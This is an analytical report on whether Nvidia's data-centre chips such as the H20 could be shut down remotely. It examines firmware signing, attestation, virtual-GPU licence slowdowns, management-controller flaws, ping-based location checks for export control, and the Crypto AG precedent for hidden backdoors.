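2. The Nvidia driver, running on the server's central processor, puts the chip's main firmware into ordinary memory and tells the security processor where to find it.
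3. The security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of that firmware and, if the signature is valid, lets the piece run.
4. That piece copies the rest of the firmware into the chip's memory, checks it too, and starts the processor that manages the GPU.

Engineers call the permanent starting point the hardware root of trust because every later check depends on it. In the Linux kernel documentation, *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the same sequence for Blackwell, the next generation.

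Secure start-up fully meets the requirement for a key, because only Nvidia, or someone with its signing key, can change how the chip behaves at the firmware level. It also provides part of the disabling effect, since a chip without valid firmware does not work. But this happens when firmware is missing or altered, and nobody outside the building can trigger it unless they can already reach the server.

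Whether an owner can remove a harmful firmware version depends on where the firmware is stored. The main firmware usually comes with the driver and loads afresh at each start, so an owner can remove a bad version by going back to an older driver. Other firmware stays in memory on the board when the power is off, and some of it may be impossible to reverse. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use confidential-computing features on Hopper, the H20's generation, that Nvidia does not support returning from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. Makers often block such returns to keep an intruder from restoring a version with a known flaw, but the same block would prevent an owner from going back if the new version turned out to be harmful.

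### What attestation can and cannot do

Each chip also has a permanent identity, because Nvidia burns a unique secret key into its tiny fuses during manufacturing. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. According to Gu and colleagues, a report contains 64 records, each with a short digital fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware.

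A program called a verifier then checks the report. It follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to Nvidia, and uses an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the fingerprints with reference values, which it also gets from Nvidia. If anything doesn't match, the verifier flags that the chip is not in the expected state.

If Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, the chip would fail its check but could carry on with ordinary work, because revocation sends no command to the chip. The exception is confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data outside the chip so that the company running the data centre cannot read it. Gu and colleagues say the verifier runs inside the customer's own virtual machine and the customer decides whether to proceed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes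 a stricter arrangement, in which the GPU releases the session's encryption keys only after the checks succeed. A customer who depends on confidential computing could therefore lose it if Nvidia revoked the certificate.

Attestation matters more for choosing which chips to disable. A harmful function that could read a chip's permanent identity could disable only the chips on a list.

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses the same reports. Nvidia says that the service's integrity checks run daily or on demand, and that customers can save a sample of the collected data to their own disks to see what is sent out. The service offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two generations after Hopper, so it cannot check the firmware of an H20, which is a Hopper chip. Its agent is read-only. A future version could do more than read data, as any program on the server could,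 but customers could look for such a change in the published source code.

### Licences that slow a virtual GPU

Nvidia already sells software that slows a virtual GPU when a licence is missing. A virtual GPU is a chip, or a share of one, that software assigns to a virtual machine. Cloud companies use virtual GPUs to divide one expensive chip among several customers.

The virtual machine requests a licence from a server when it starts. Nvidia's *Licensing* says that without one, the machine runs at full speed for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops "to an idle level". A licensed machine that loses contact with the server has seven days by default before it slows down. Full speed returns as soon as the machine gets a valid licence. An older manual for graphics customers, Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, says that without a licence, performance falls after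 20 minutes and CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU for general calculations, stops working after 24 hours.

Customers can use a licence server that Nvidia hosts or run one on their own premises. The hosted server meets the first three requirements, with the network as the path, the licence as the key and the slowdown as the effect. The slowdown also lasts, but only while the owner uses virtual GPUs, where restarting the virtual machine delays it by just another 20 minutes. Rafay, which sells GPU management software, says Nvidia's driver handles standard CUDA work without this licence when a chip runs without virtualisation.

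The H20 can also be used with Nvidia's virtual GPU software. *NVIDIA vGPU for Compute*, an unofficial guide, lists it among the GPUs that need extra settings in some large virtual machines. An H20 owner who chose virtual GPUs and Nvidia's hosted licence server would therefore depend on a service that Nvidia controls. This arrangement comes very close to a kill switch under the broad definition. Nvidia's manuals describe it as a way to collect payment, and nothing in them suggests that the company has used it against a paying customer.

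Nvidia's December 2025 denial, carried by Wccftech, covered only features "within Nvidia GPUs". It remains true as worded, because software around the GPU enforces the licence, but that distinction may not reassure a customer whose virtual machines have slowed severely.

### The management controller needs no help from Nvidia

The server's management controller is the most practical way to shut down an AI chip from another building. Besides cutting the power, an administrator can use it to limit how much power an Nvidia-branded DGX B300 server draws, according to Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support*. That would slow the machine down. To install firmware through the controller on the earlier H100 and H200 machines, the administrator needs the controller's network address, a user name and a password, according to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*.

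Those credentials normally belong to the owner, so this is ordinary remote administration. It becomes a remote disable when someone else gains access. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software made by the American company AMI. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could bypass the login, take control of the server, tamper with its firmware and leave parts of the main board unusable.

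In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first management-controller flaw listed there. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record of the flaw, includes an instruction to apply the maker's fixes or, where none exist, stop using the product.

The flaw met all four requirements without any hidden function in the GPU or any involvement by Nvidia. It provided the path and a way around the key, and damage to the main board would survive a restart. Owners can block most such attacks by keeping the controllers on a separate network that outsiders cannot reach. The case is not evidence for or against any chipmaker's honesty. But a buyer who spends heavily on inspecting the GPU and ignores the controller could still lose every server through a flaw in the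 controller.

| Feature | Path | Key | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure start-up | None | Only firmware with Nvidia's signature runs | A chip without valid firmware does not work | The first check is permanent |
| Signed firmware | Someone has to install it | Nvidia's signature | Whatever Nvidia writes into it | Can survive a restart; the owner may be unable to return to an older version |
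| Identity and attestation | Reports go out; no commands come in | Proves which chip it is | None on ordinary work; may block confidential computing | The identity is permanent |
| Driver updates | Yes, if the owner installs them | Nvidia's signature on the firmware inside | Can slow particular kinds of work | Usually ends when the owner restores an older driver |
| Telemetry agent | Data goes out; no commands come in | None | None | None |
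| Licence server for virtual GPUs | Yes, over the network; isolated sites use files | A valid licence | Computing falls to an idle level | Lasts until a licence arrives, but only on virtual GPUs |
| Management controller | Yes, through its own network connection | The controller's login, or a flaw that avoids it | Turns off, slows or damages the server | Staff can reverse a power cut; damaged firmware may need repair |

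No single Nvidia feature in the table meets all four requirements on a chip that runs without virtualisation. Signed firmware and driver updates together come closest, but they can't be installed without the owner's involvement, and they contain no disabling function, so Nvidia would have to write one.

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has openly built a function to slow its customers' chips before. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up Nvidia's gaming cards to earn Ethereum by running calculations on them. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the software for a new card, the RTX 3060, would recognise these calculations and cut their speed by about half. Games would run as usual, and Nvidia would sell miners a separate product.

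An Nvidia spokesman said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the mining limit, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Clarifies That GeForce RTX Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter Goes beyond Drivers*. Sophos, a security company, compared the limit to a denial-of-service attack on the owner's program, though one that Nvidia had carried out deliberately and in public. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that Nvidia also promised not to limit cards it had already sold.

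The RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining failed within weeks. Nvidia confirmed to reporters that a driver for developers had accidentally included internal code that lifted the limit on some machines, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. A later driver restored the limit, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported, and Nvidia extended the limit to other cards in the series.

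Nvidia's limit on mining speed for some RTX 30-series cards ended in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining. Owners noticed that the newest driver no longer slowed mining on their cards. The forum post *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (rjohnson11, 2022) relays a report that the release notes did not mention the change.

Nvidia's mining limiter came with the card, and nobody could send a command to slow a particular owner's machine, so it is not an example of remote disabling. It does show that Nvidia can recognise a type of calculation and slow it without stopping everything else, at least when the calculation has a distinctive pattern, as mining does. A driver later removed the limiter without announcement. That change benefited owners, but a suspicious buyer may worry that a driver can also add or remove other functions without the release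 notes mentioning it.

### What American researchers said chips could support

The idea of using these parts to enforce export controls predates the H20 dispute. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) said much of the necessary technology was already common, including on the most advanced AI chips. Its examples included iPhones, which block unauthorised apps, and Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres. It said chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the features needed.

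The CNAS study proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The licence resembles the one in Bill Foster's later plan, but CNAS would also make firmware updates compulsory, so that an owner could not keep an old version with a known flaw. Compulsory updates would also prevent a cautious military from freezing its firmware.

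CNAS thought an early version could reach exported chips in a firmware update, without new hardware, but that the full design would take leading companies between 18 months and four years of technical work. Most of the difficulty lay in protecting the module from the chip's owner. Companies do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in a laboratory, as a Chinese buyer of smuggled chips might. CNAS therefore suggested starting with chips on which inspectors could see signs of tampering.

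The Chinese regulator had described Nvidia's remote-shutdown technology as "mature", which the CNAS study only partly supports. The building blocks were mature by January 2024, but the complete system was still a proposal that could take years more work, and according to the study, the chips then on sale had only some of its parts. CNAS also insisted that its system needed no secret monitoring and no "insecure 'back doors'". It was proposing a control that buyers would know about, not the hidden function Beijing suspected. A Chinese ministry planning ten years of purchases might worry about both.

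### A cloud server and an isolated military one

How much this matters depends heavily on how the licence server is connected. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 two customers lose all contact with Nvidia. One is a cloud company that rents out virtual GPUs and uses Nvidia's hosted licence server. The other is a military data centre that has no outside connection and runs its own licence server.

At the cloud company, virtual machines that already have licences run at full speed until about 8 March and then become very slow. Any that start after 1 March run at full speed for only 20 minutes. The company could move customers to chips that run without virtualisation, but it would have to rebuild much of its service in a week.

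Staff at the military data centre would notice nothing that month. Nvidia says in its licence-system manual that an on-premises server is fully disconnected from the company, so staff download licences elsewhere and carry them in. Individual machines can also use a licence file stored on their own disks. But the files for on-premises servers now expire three years after download, so staff who downloaded theirs on 1 January 2027 would need new ones by January 2030. The military could avoid the problem by not using virtual GPUs, which it may not need unless it shares its chips among many users.

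Isolation also complicates attestation. The usual check uses Nvidia's online services to look up revoked certificates and the reference values for correct firmware, but an air-gapped machine cannot reach those services directly. Staff could bring in saved copies of the reference values, but they would not learn of certificates Nvidia revoked afterwards.

### An update under government order

Nvidia's denials deal mainly with functions that are already in its chips. A government could get a similar result later by ordering the company to write a harmful update. No such order to Nvidia is publicly known. The technical steps would be fairly simple:

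1. Nvidia's engineers write firmware that stops the chip on a certain date, or when it fails to receive a renewal.
2. The company signs the firmware and includes it in a regular driver release.
3. Customers install the driver, as they do every few months, to get bug fixes and support for new AI software.
4. Each chip checks the signature, finds it genuine and runs the firmware.

Every security feature would have worked properly without stopping the harmful firmware. The signature shows who approved the firmware but does not show whether it is safe. Attestation would not help much either, because it checks the firmware against reference values from Nvidia, and the harmful version would match them.

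If Nvidia sent a special version of its firmware only to certain customers, that version's fingerprint would differ from everyone else's, and customers who compared fingerprints could notice. Nvidia could avoid this by sending everyone the same firmware, with instructions to disable only the chips whose identities were on a list. But then customers in friendly countries would be running the same code, and their security researchers might find those instructions.

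A hidden function is in the chip from the first day and could affect even an owner who never installs an update, provided that its trigger can reach the chip. A harmful update works only if the owner installs it, takes months to spread, and leaves a file that investigators can examine afterwards. A military that freezes its firmware is therefore largely safe from harmful updates, while a cloud company that installs every security fix promptly, as it should, is an easier target for them.

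In its August 2025 post, Nvidia said that building in such controls "never will be" how trustworthy systems are made. That reads as a promise about both present and future products. But it does not show what Nvidia would do under a lawful, secret order, and a Chinese buyer has no court that would enforce the promise.

### The evidence on the H20

The Chinese regulator's statement, as translated by Geopolitechs, cites no test of the H20, so the best outside evidence is the work by Gu and colleagues on the H100. Their findings do not include a remote disable or a hidden tracking function. They did find other weaknesses, which they reported to Nvidia. For example, some information about the commands passing between the driver and the chip was readable when it should have been encrypted, and an attacker who controlled the server might have been able to repeat or reorder commands.

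The researchers also scanned the chip's control registers, small storage locations through which software reads and changes its settings. In normal use, about 8% of roughly 4.2 million locations returned a value. In confidential-computing mode, almost all of them returned zero, but 1,042 still gave values. Nvidia has published no documentation explaining what each of these does, and the researchers asked the company to explain them. Undocumented registers are normal in complex chips and aren't a sign of a backdoor, but outsiders have to take much of the design on trust.

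This study is only weak evidence that no kill switch exists, because the researchers were not looking for one. They examined whether data stayed secret and unaltered, and explicitly excluded attacks that stop a machine from working. They also had no access to much of the firmware. The H20 comes from the same generation as the H100, but it is a separate product and could have different firmware.

The absence of a finding is stronger evidence against a function that regularly reports to an outside address than against one that stays inactive until it receives a rare signal. A chip that reported regularly would have to send its messages through the server, and Chinese cloud companies can monitor what leaves their networks. An inactive function would give them nothing to observe until the signal arrived.

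Finding nothing after years of use is stronger evidence against a hidden function that sends regular reports than against a silent one. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 2% chance that the H20 contains a hidden function. If the function sends regular reports, years of use and network monitoring might have a 90% chance of exposing it. If they expose nothing, the buyer's estimate should fall to (0.02 × 0.1) ÷ (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98), or about 0.2%. For a silent function, the chance of exposure might be only 5%, and the same calculation gives 1.9%. The starting estimate and the chances of exposure are guesses, and only a search aimed at silent functions could make the second result much smaller.

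## Whether location can be checked without giving control of the chip

Someone can estimate where an AI chip is by timing its replies to messages, but this doesn't let them slow or stop the chip. The check involves control only if the maker or a government responds to a missing or suspicious reply by restricting the chip itself.

### How a reply limits distance

Ping-based verification needs a server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark, and a chip with its own secret signing key. One check has four steps:

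1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and uses the matching public key to confirm that this particular chip signed this particular number.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

The message has to go out and come back, and it cannot travel faster than light, so the distance d is at most ct/2, where c is the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond) and t is the round-trip time.

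Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending it a message. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 1,200 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which makes the realistic limit about 800 km. Either limit rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, but not Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 km away. This is enough for an official who only wants to know whether the chip is in mainland China, since no part of the mainland is within 1,200 km of Singapore.

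The check is harder near China. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to prove that a chip was on the Vietnamese side. That time includes computing the chip's signature, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum possible distance between the chip and the landmark. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends dense networks of landmarks near places where the risk of diversion is high.

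### Can a smuggler fake the reply?

A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen could put an ordinary computer in Singapore to receive the challenge. But that computer does not have the chip's key, so it has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds, so the landmark cannot rule out Shenzhen. Congested networks and roundabout routes also add time, so delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. An honest owner with a poor connection may therefore fail a check. To reduce this risk, the landmark can send many challenges and keep only the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough.

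Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also shorten the delay by using private fibre and other fast links. This works only against a checker who assumes typical internet speeds. For example, if a smuggler had a perfectly straight fibre from Shenzhen that carried messages at 200 km per millisecond, the reply would arrive after 26 milliseconds. A checker who assumed 100 km per millisecond would then place the chip 1,300 km away, half the true distance. A checker who uses the full speed of light can't be fooled this way, but gets a looser limit on the chip's distance.

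The proof also depends on the key never leaving the chip. If someone copied the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could sign the challenge almost at once while the chip worked in Shenzhen. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the key as impossible to extract, but GeoComply sells location checks. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. It proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, a method its researchers tested on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips.

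Each chip has a different key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys unless a flaw allowed a shortcut. Taking over a landmark might be easier. Avellar and Grunewald point out that anyone who controls one can falsify the times it records.

This method of checking location works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, but smugglers usually divert chips in transit. A government would therefore need a register of exported chips to notice that some had never checked in.

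### Tests and costs

Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 that used Google cloud servers as landmarks. This suggests that a location-checking service could rent much of its network. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives its accuracy.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives measurements for a cloud server with a newer Nvidia chip, the B200. The researchers compared the server's claimed site with 11 false locations around the world. With replies from 30 landmarks, the tightest limit was 3,168 km, which ruled out nine of the false locations. With 169 measuring points, they placed the server within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out all 11. One of the 169 reported an impossibly fast reply because its operator had registered it in the wrong place, and the calculation discarded it.

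That is good evidence that timing can locate a server to within a country, given enough landmarks. The researchers did not test the rest of the scheme, because they did not use a key from Nvidia and nobody was trying to cheat them.

Cost estimates have risen as researchers have planned for more landmark servers. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the total at under $1 million. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this covered several years and assumed "several dozen" servers. The institute's later figure, cited by Transformer, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald use the same range and add as much as $1 million for writing the firmware.

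Spread over a million chips, even the top of that range is $12.50 per chip per year, for hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars. That amount covers only the measurements. Someone also has to keep the register, contact owners whose chips have stopped responding, and send inspectors to suspicious sites.

A September 2026 CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ping checks with the alternatives. They judged each method by whether outsiders could verify the result, how accurate it was, how well it resisted cheating and how often it could be repeated. Only pings and physical inspections passed all four tests. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar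 than pings in any scenario.

Because the result held in every scenario, it does not depend on one favorable assumption, but all the scenarios came from the same model and none involved a real smuggler. CSET concluded that ping checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would produce useful leads, but that they had significant shortcomings that people had paid too little attention to. It advised letting companies try different methods before the Commerce Department required one.

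### Inspections, returns and company statements

An inspector can check a chip that has no location function, but can also be deceived. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme replaced servers already sent to China with non-working copies that had the right labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. A copy with no working chip could not have signed a challenge, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to pick out suspicious machines and then checking a running chip's identity with a challenge.

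They also propose a method that needs no site visit. Officials would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or another approved office. They argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace failed chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

| Method | What it needs from the chip | How an owner might cheat | What else the checker learns |
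|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | A signed reply over a network | Extract the key or take over a landmark | The network address, and when the chip is online |
| On-site inspection | Nothing, though a signed reply helps | Show copies, or bring chips back for the visit | The site's size, layout and security |
| Live video tour | Nothing | Stage the room or generate a false video | Whatever the camera shows |
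| Random return | The chip has to leave the site | Send a copy with the right serial number | Anything an examination of the chip reveals |
| Company attestation | Nothing | Make a false statement or forge records | Only what the company reports |

Avellar and Grunewald rate returning chips for inspection as highly effective, while CSET found that returns by mail were not secure enough. CSET's doubt seems justified if embassy staff check only the label, since smugglers who can copy a server can also fake its label. The doubt is less convincing if staff switch on the chip and have it sign a cryptographic challenge.

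A company's own attestation of where its chips are is the least intrusive check on the owner, but also the weakest evidence. It may be reasonable for a large American cloud company, which would risk its business by lying. It would be a poor check on a new company in Singapore whose owners are themselves under suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out that even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using the chip.

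### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia is already introducing a form of location checking. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported on 9 December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software would be an optional update and would use the chips' confidential-computing features. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence the same month. Avellar and Grunewald say the location feature works on the ping principle, with Nvidia's servers measuring the delays.

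Besides location, the service collects data on the chips' condition and firmware. Martin says it is free and has a display where a customer can see its GPUs around the world. Nvidia runs the cloud service that receives the data, so both Nvidia and the customer can see it. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits" (BIS is the US Bureau of Industry and Security). This suggests that customers show officials the results, rather than officials watching a live map. But a customer has to assume that Nvidia would hand over the data if American law required it.

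According to Nvidia, the program on the customer's servers is read-only, so it cannot send a chip a command to slow down or stop. If a neocloud removed the program, Nvidia could refuse to sell it more chips or support the ones it had, but those chips would keep working.

When Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026, it said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a substantial trial, but only about a third the size of Nvidia's reported H20 order for China in July 2025. The announcement did not extend the requirement to other buyers, such as a foreign manufacturer or ministry with its own data centre. Nvidia said it would also continue to check on chips at customers' sites after delivery.

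Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval for their GPUs. That supports the argument that checks could lead to more exports, although Rudometkin also worried that the new licensing rules would slow honest buyers.

CSET instead recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia profits from selling chips and now also operates the system that could show where they went. An independent operator would have less reason to overlook a good customer's missing chips. A foreign buyer might still prefer Nvidia, because an operator certified by the American government could appear to be working for that government.

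The earlier argument about feasibility matters less now that Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs, which is much better evidence than anything Nvidia had said. Nvidia had already said publicly that location software was feasible, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also reports. That conceded much the same as the private assurances Congressman Bill Foster later described to MIT Technology Review, although the magazine considered those assurances more than Nvidia had ever said publicly, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

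Nvidia has been more reluctant to say whether the service can catch smugglers. When the magazine asked in October, the company did not answer directly. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", which it called a drop in the bucket compared with China's own computing capacity. A month later, Nvidia was presenting the same software as a way to combat smuggling.

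### When a missed check stops the chip

A ping check does not need to send its result to the chip. A scheme that only records results, or that sends an inspector after several missed checks, gives nobody the ability to disable the chip.

Designers can make a location check control the chip in two ways. The first is geofencing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that works out where it is and restricts its own operation in an area under export controls. The second is to make the chip depend on passing regular checks. This can give whoever runs the landmark servers used for the checks a kill switch, even though nobody has to send a shutdown command and an honest owner should always pass.

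Suppose a foreign ministry owns 10,000 chips, and the firmware lets each one run only if it has passed a location check in the past 30 days. On 1 March, during a dispute, the operator of the landmarks stops answering the ministry's chips. By 31 March all 10,000 have stopped, though the operator has sent no command. The ministry can't protect itself by disconnecting the chips, because disconnected chips miss their checks too. The chips could also stop by accident if an undersea cable were cut or the company running the landmarks went bankrupt.

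In a second version of this system, the landmarks, messages and 30-day period are the same, but a missed check leads to a letter and then a visit from an inspector. After the dispute begins, the ministry receives many letters, but its chips keep working. Both versions measure location the same way, so a buyer who wants to know whether a location check is safe has to read the rule about missed replies and find out whether the firmware enforces it.

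Some penalties fall between these extremes. A government might refuse the owner further export licences, which would limit its expansion but not affect the chips it already has. A maker might withhold firmware updates from chips that had missed their checks. These would still run at full speed but would be exposed to any flaws discovered later. Over several years the missing updates could become a serious problem, especially for a cloud company whose customers expect secure machines.

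The June 2026 wording of the Chip Security Act does not require a chip to shut down automatically if it misses a location check. According to Bot Mutiny, Congressman Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require someone to verify a valid operating licence before an advanced GPU could connect. If the licence also had to be renewed, and renewal depended on location, a failed location check could stop the chip from connecting, which is the ministry's problem.

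### Isolated and secret military sites

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats compatibility with air-gapped sites, which cannot respond to pings, as an open question. The on-site audits that the CAIS Action Fund points to would solve the technical problem for a bank or a laboratory. But a military would have to let in auditors acceptable to Washington, who would see how many chips it had and might learn a lot about what they were for.

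Audits don't help a site whose existence is secret. The version of the bill that Rehman quotes has auditors visit the "end-user's approved destination", so the owner has to declare the place before anyone can inspect it. Take a country on good but not close terms with the United States. Its defence ministry legally buys 4,000 chips, installs 3,000 in a known data centre near the capital and wants to put the other 1,000 in a hidden bunker. Each method of checking the bunker's chips would give something away:

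- For a ping, the ministry has to connect the bunker to an outside network. The delay limits the distance to the bunker, and the network address and route may reveal much more.
- For a company attestation, someone has to account for all 4,000 chips, including repairs and disposal. The ministry would have to trust a company that Washington trusts with at least part of the secret.
- A random return does not name the bunker, but a deadline of 24 to 48 hours shows that it is not far from the embassy. The chip also spends time in American hands. A cautious ministry would not put it back into a secret system afterwards, so every return would cost it a chip.

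*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a design that would reveal less. A device could contact a landmark without identifying itself, measure its own location and report only that it was in an allowed area. If that area were the whole country, the report would reveal almost nothing about where in the country the device was. But the device would still need a connection, and the military would have to trust it to send nothing else, which a military would do only if it already had little fear of the chip.

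Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check whether their neighbours are still present. These checks could run inside an air gap, and they would make it hard to remove a few machines unnoticed. But they show only that the machines are together, so the ministry could move all 1,000 to another country as a group and the checks would still pass. Someone would also have to carry the results out of the bunker.

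Refusing location checks also reveals information. Suppose a ministry has 4,000 chips, and 3,000 answer the checks from the capital while 1,000 do not. American officials can infer that the ministry probably has an offline site, which could hold up to 1,000 of these chips. If those 1,000 answered during testing and then all stopped on the same day, officials also know when the ministry moved or disconnected them. The ministry could hide this pattern by keeping all 4,000 offline, but it would then lose the benefits of a connected data centre and look more like a smuggler.

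The June text lets the Commerce Department approve other methods, so it could accept a friendly government's written assurance in place of a technical check. That would keep a bunker's location secret, but the United States would have to take the government's word for where the chips are. Washington would offer this most readily to close allies, who have the least reason to fear an American shutdown. China's armed forces would gain nothing from it, because they cannot legally buy the chips and would stop any smuggled ones from reporting their location. The difficulty is greatest for militaries between those two groups, which can buy American chips legally but are not trusted enough to be excused from checks they are wary of accepting.

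## Whether a supplier can prove that no hidden function exists

Testing can prove that a chip has a hidden function, but it cannot prove that the chip has none. Nvidia's denial therefore could not settle its dispute with Beijing, even if it was true. Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 128-bit number. There are 2¹²⁸ such numbers, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a laboratory that tried a billion every second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Until the laboratory tried the right number, the chip would behave exactly like one with no shutdown function.

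An examiner can look for the hidden circuit instead of guessing the number that triggers it. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) describes three ways to do this. Taking a chip apart and mapping all its circuits is extremely slow and expensive, and can miss tampering that affects only a few chips in a batch. Feeding in test signals and checking the responses will miss a function with a rare trigger. Measuring the chip's power use, emissions and timing can expose unexpected activity, but it needs very sensitive equipment and works best with a clean chip for comparison. All three methods are much harder to use on an Nvidia H100 than on a simple chip, because the H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

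A test also convinces only people who trust the tester. If Nvidia runs it, Beijing still has to rely on Nvidia's word. If a Chinese government laboratory runs it and reports a backdoor, Washington will suspect a political motive. Either tester would also have to show that the chips it tested were the same as those customers received and ran the same firmware.

### Crypto AG

For decades, governments trusted the Swiss company Crypto AG to protect their secret messages. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In June 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the buyers' names. These details come from *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of a Washington Post investigation that drew on the CIA's classified history of the operation.

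Crypto sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to everyone else. The NSA had helped design the weakened machines' encryption so that the output looked random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The machines did not transmit their keys or contain a crude backdoor. Crypto's secret owners wanted weaknesses that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that the company could pass off as mistakes if anyone noticed.

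GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found that Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build flaws into machines for export. The army's signals office advised getting a suspect machine from abroad, but didn't obtain one until 1982. A year later, even with an insider's specific accusation and a machine to take apart, the office concluded that it could neither prove the tampering nor rule it out, though the circuits did not match the user manual.

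The police tried again in 1994. They questioned more than 20 current and former employees and directors, and finished in May 1995 without learning who owned the company. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 but did not tell the country's political leaders. Newspapers exposed parts of the operation in 1995. The full story came out in February 2020, 50 years after the purchase and 43 years after the first tip.

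Crypto's denials worked. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its Crypto machines had helped the British in the Falklands War. The company sent its scientific adviser, who was secretly working with the CIA, to tell the Argentines that its main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. In 1994 Crypto's chief executive appeared on Swiss television and denied things he knew to be true. According to the CIA's history, his convincing performance may have saved the operation.

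A Chinese official who knew this history would give little weight to any chief executive's denial. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto because they suspected its ties to the West, and they were right not to wait for proof. But a government that refuses every foreign product to avoid the compromised ones also gives up the rest.

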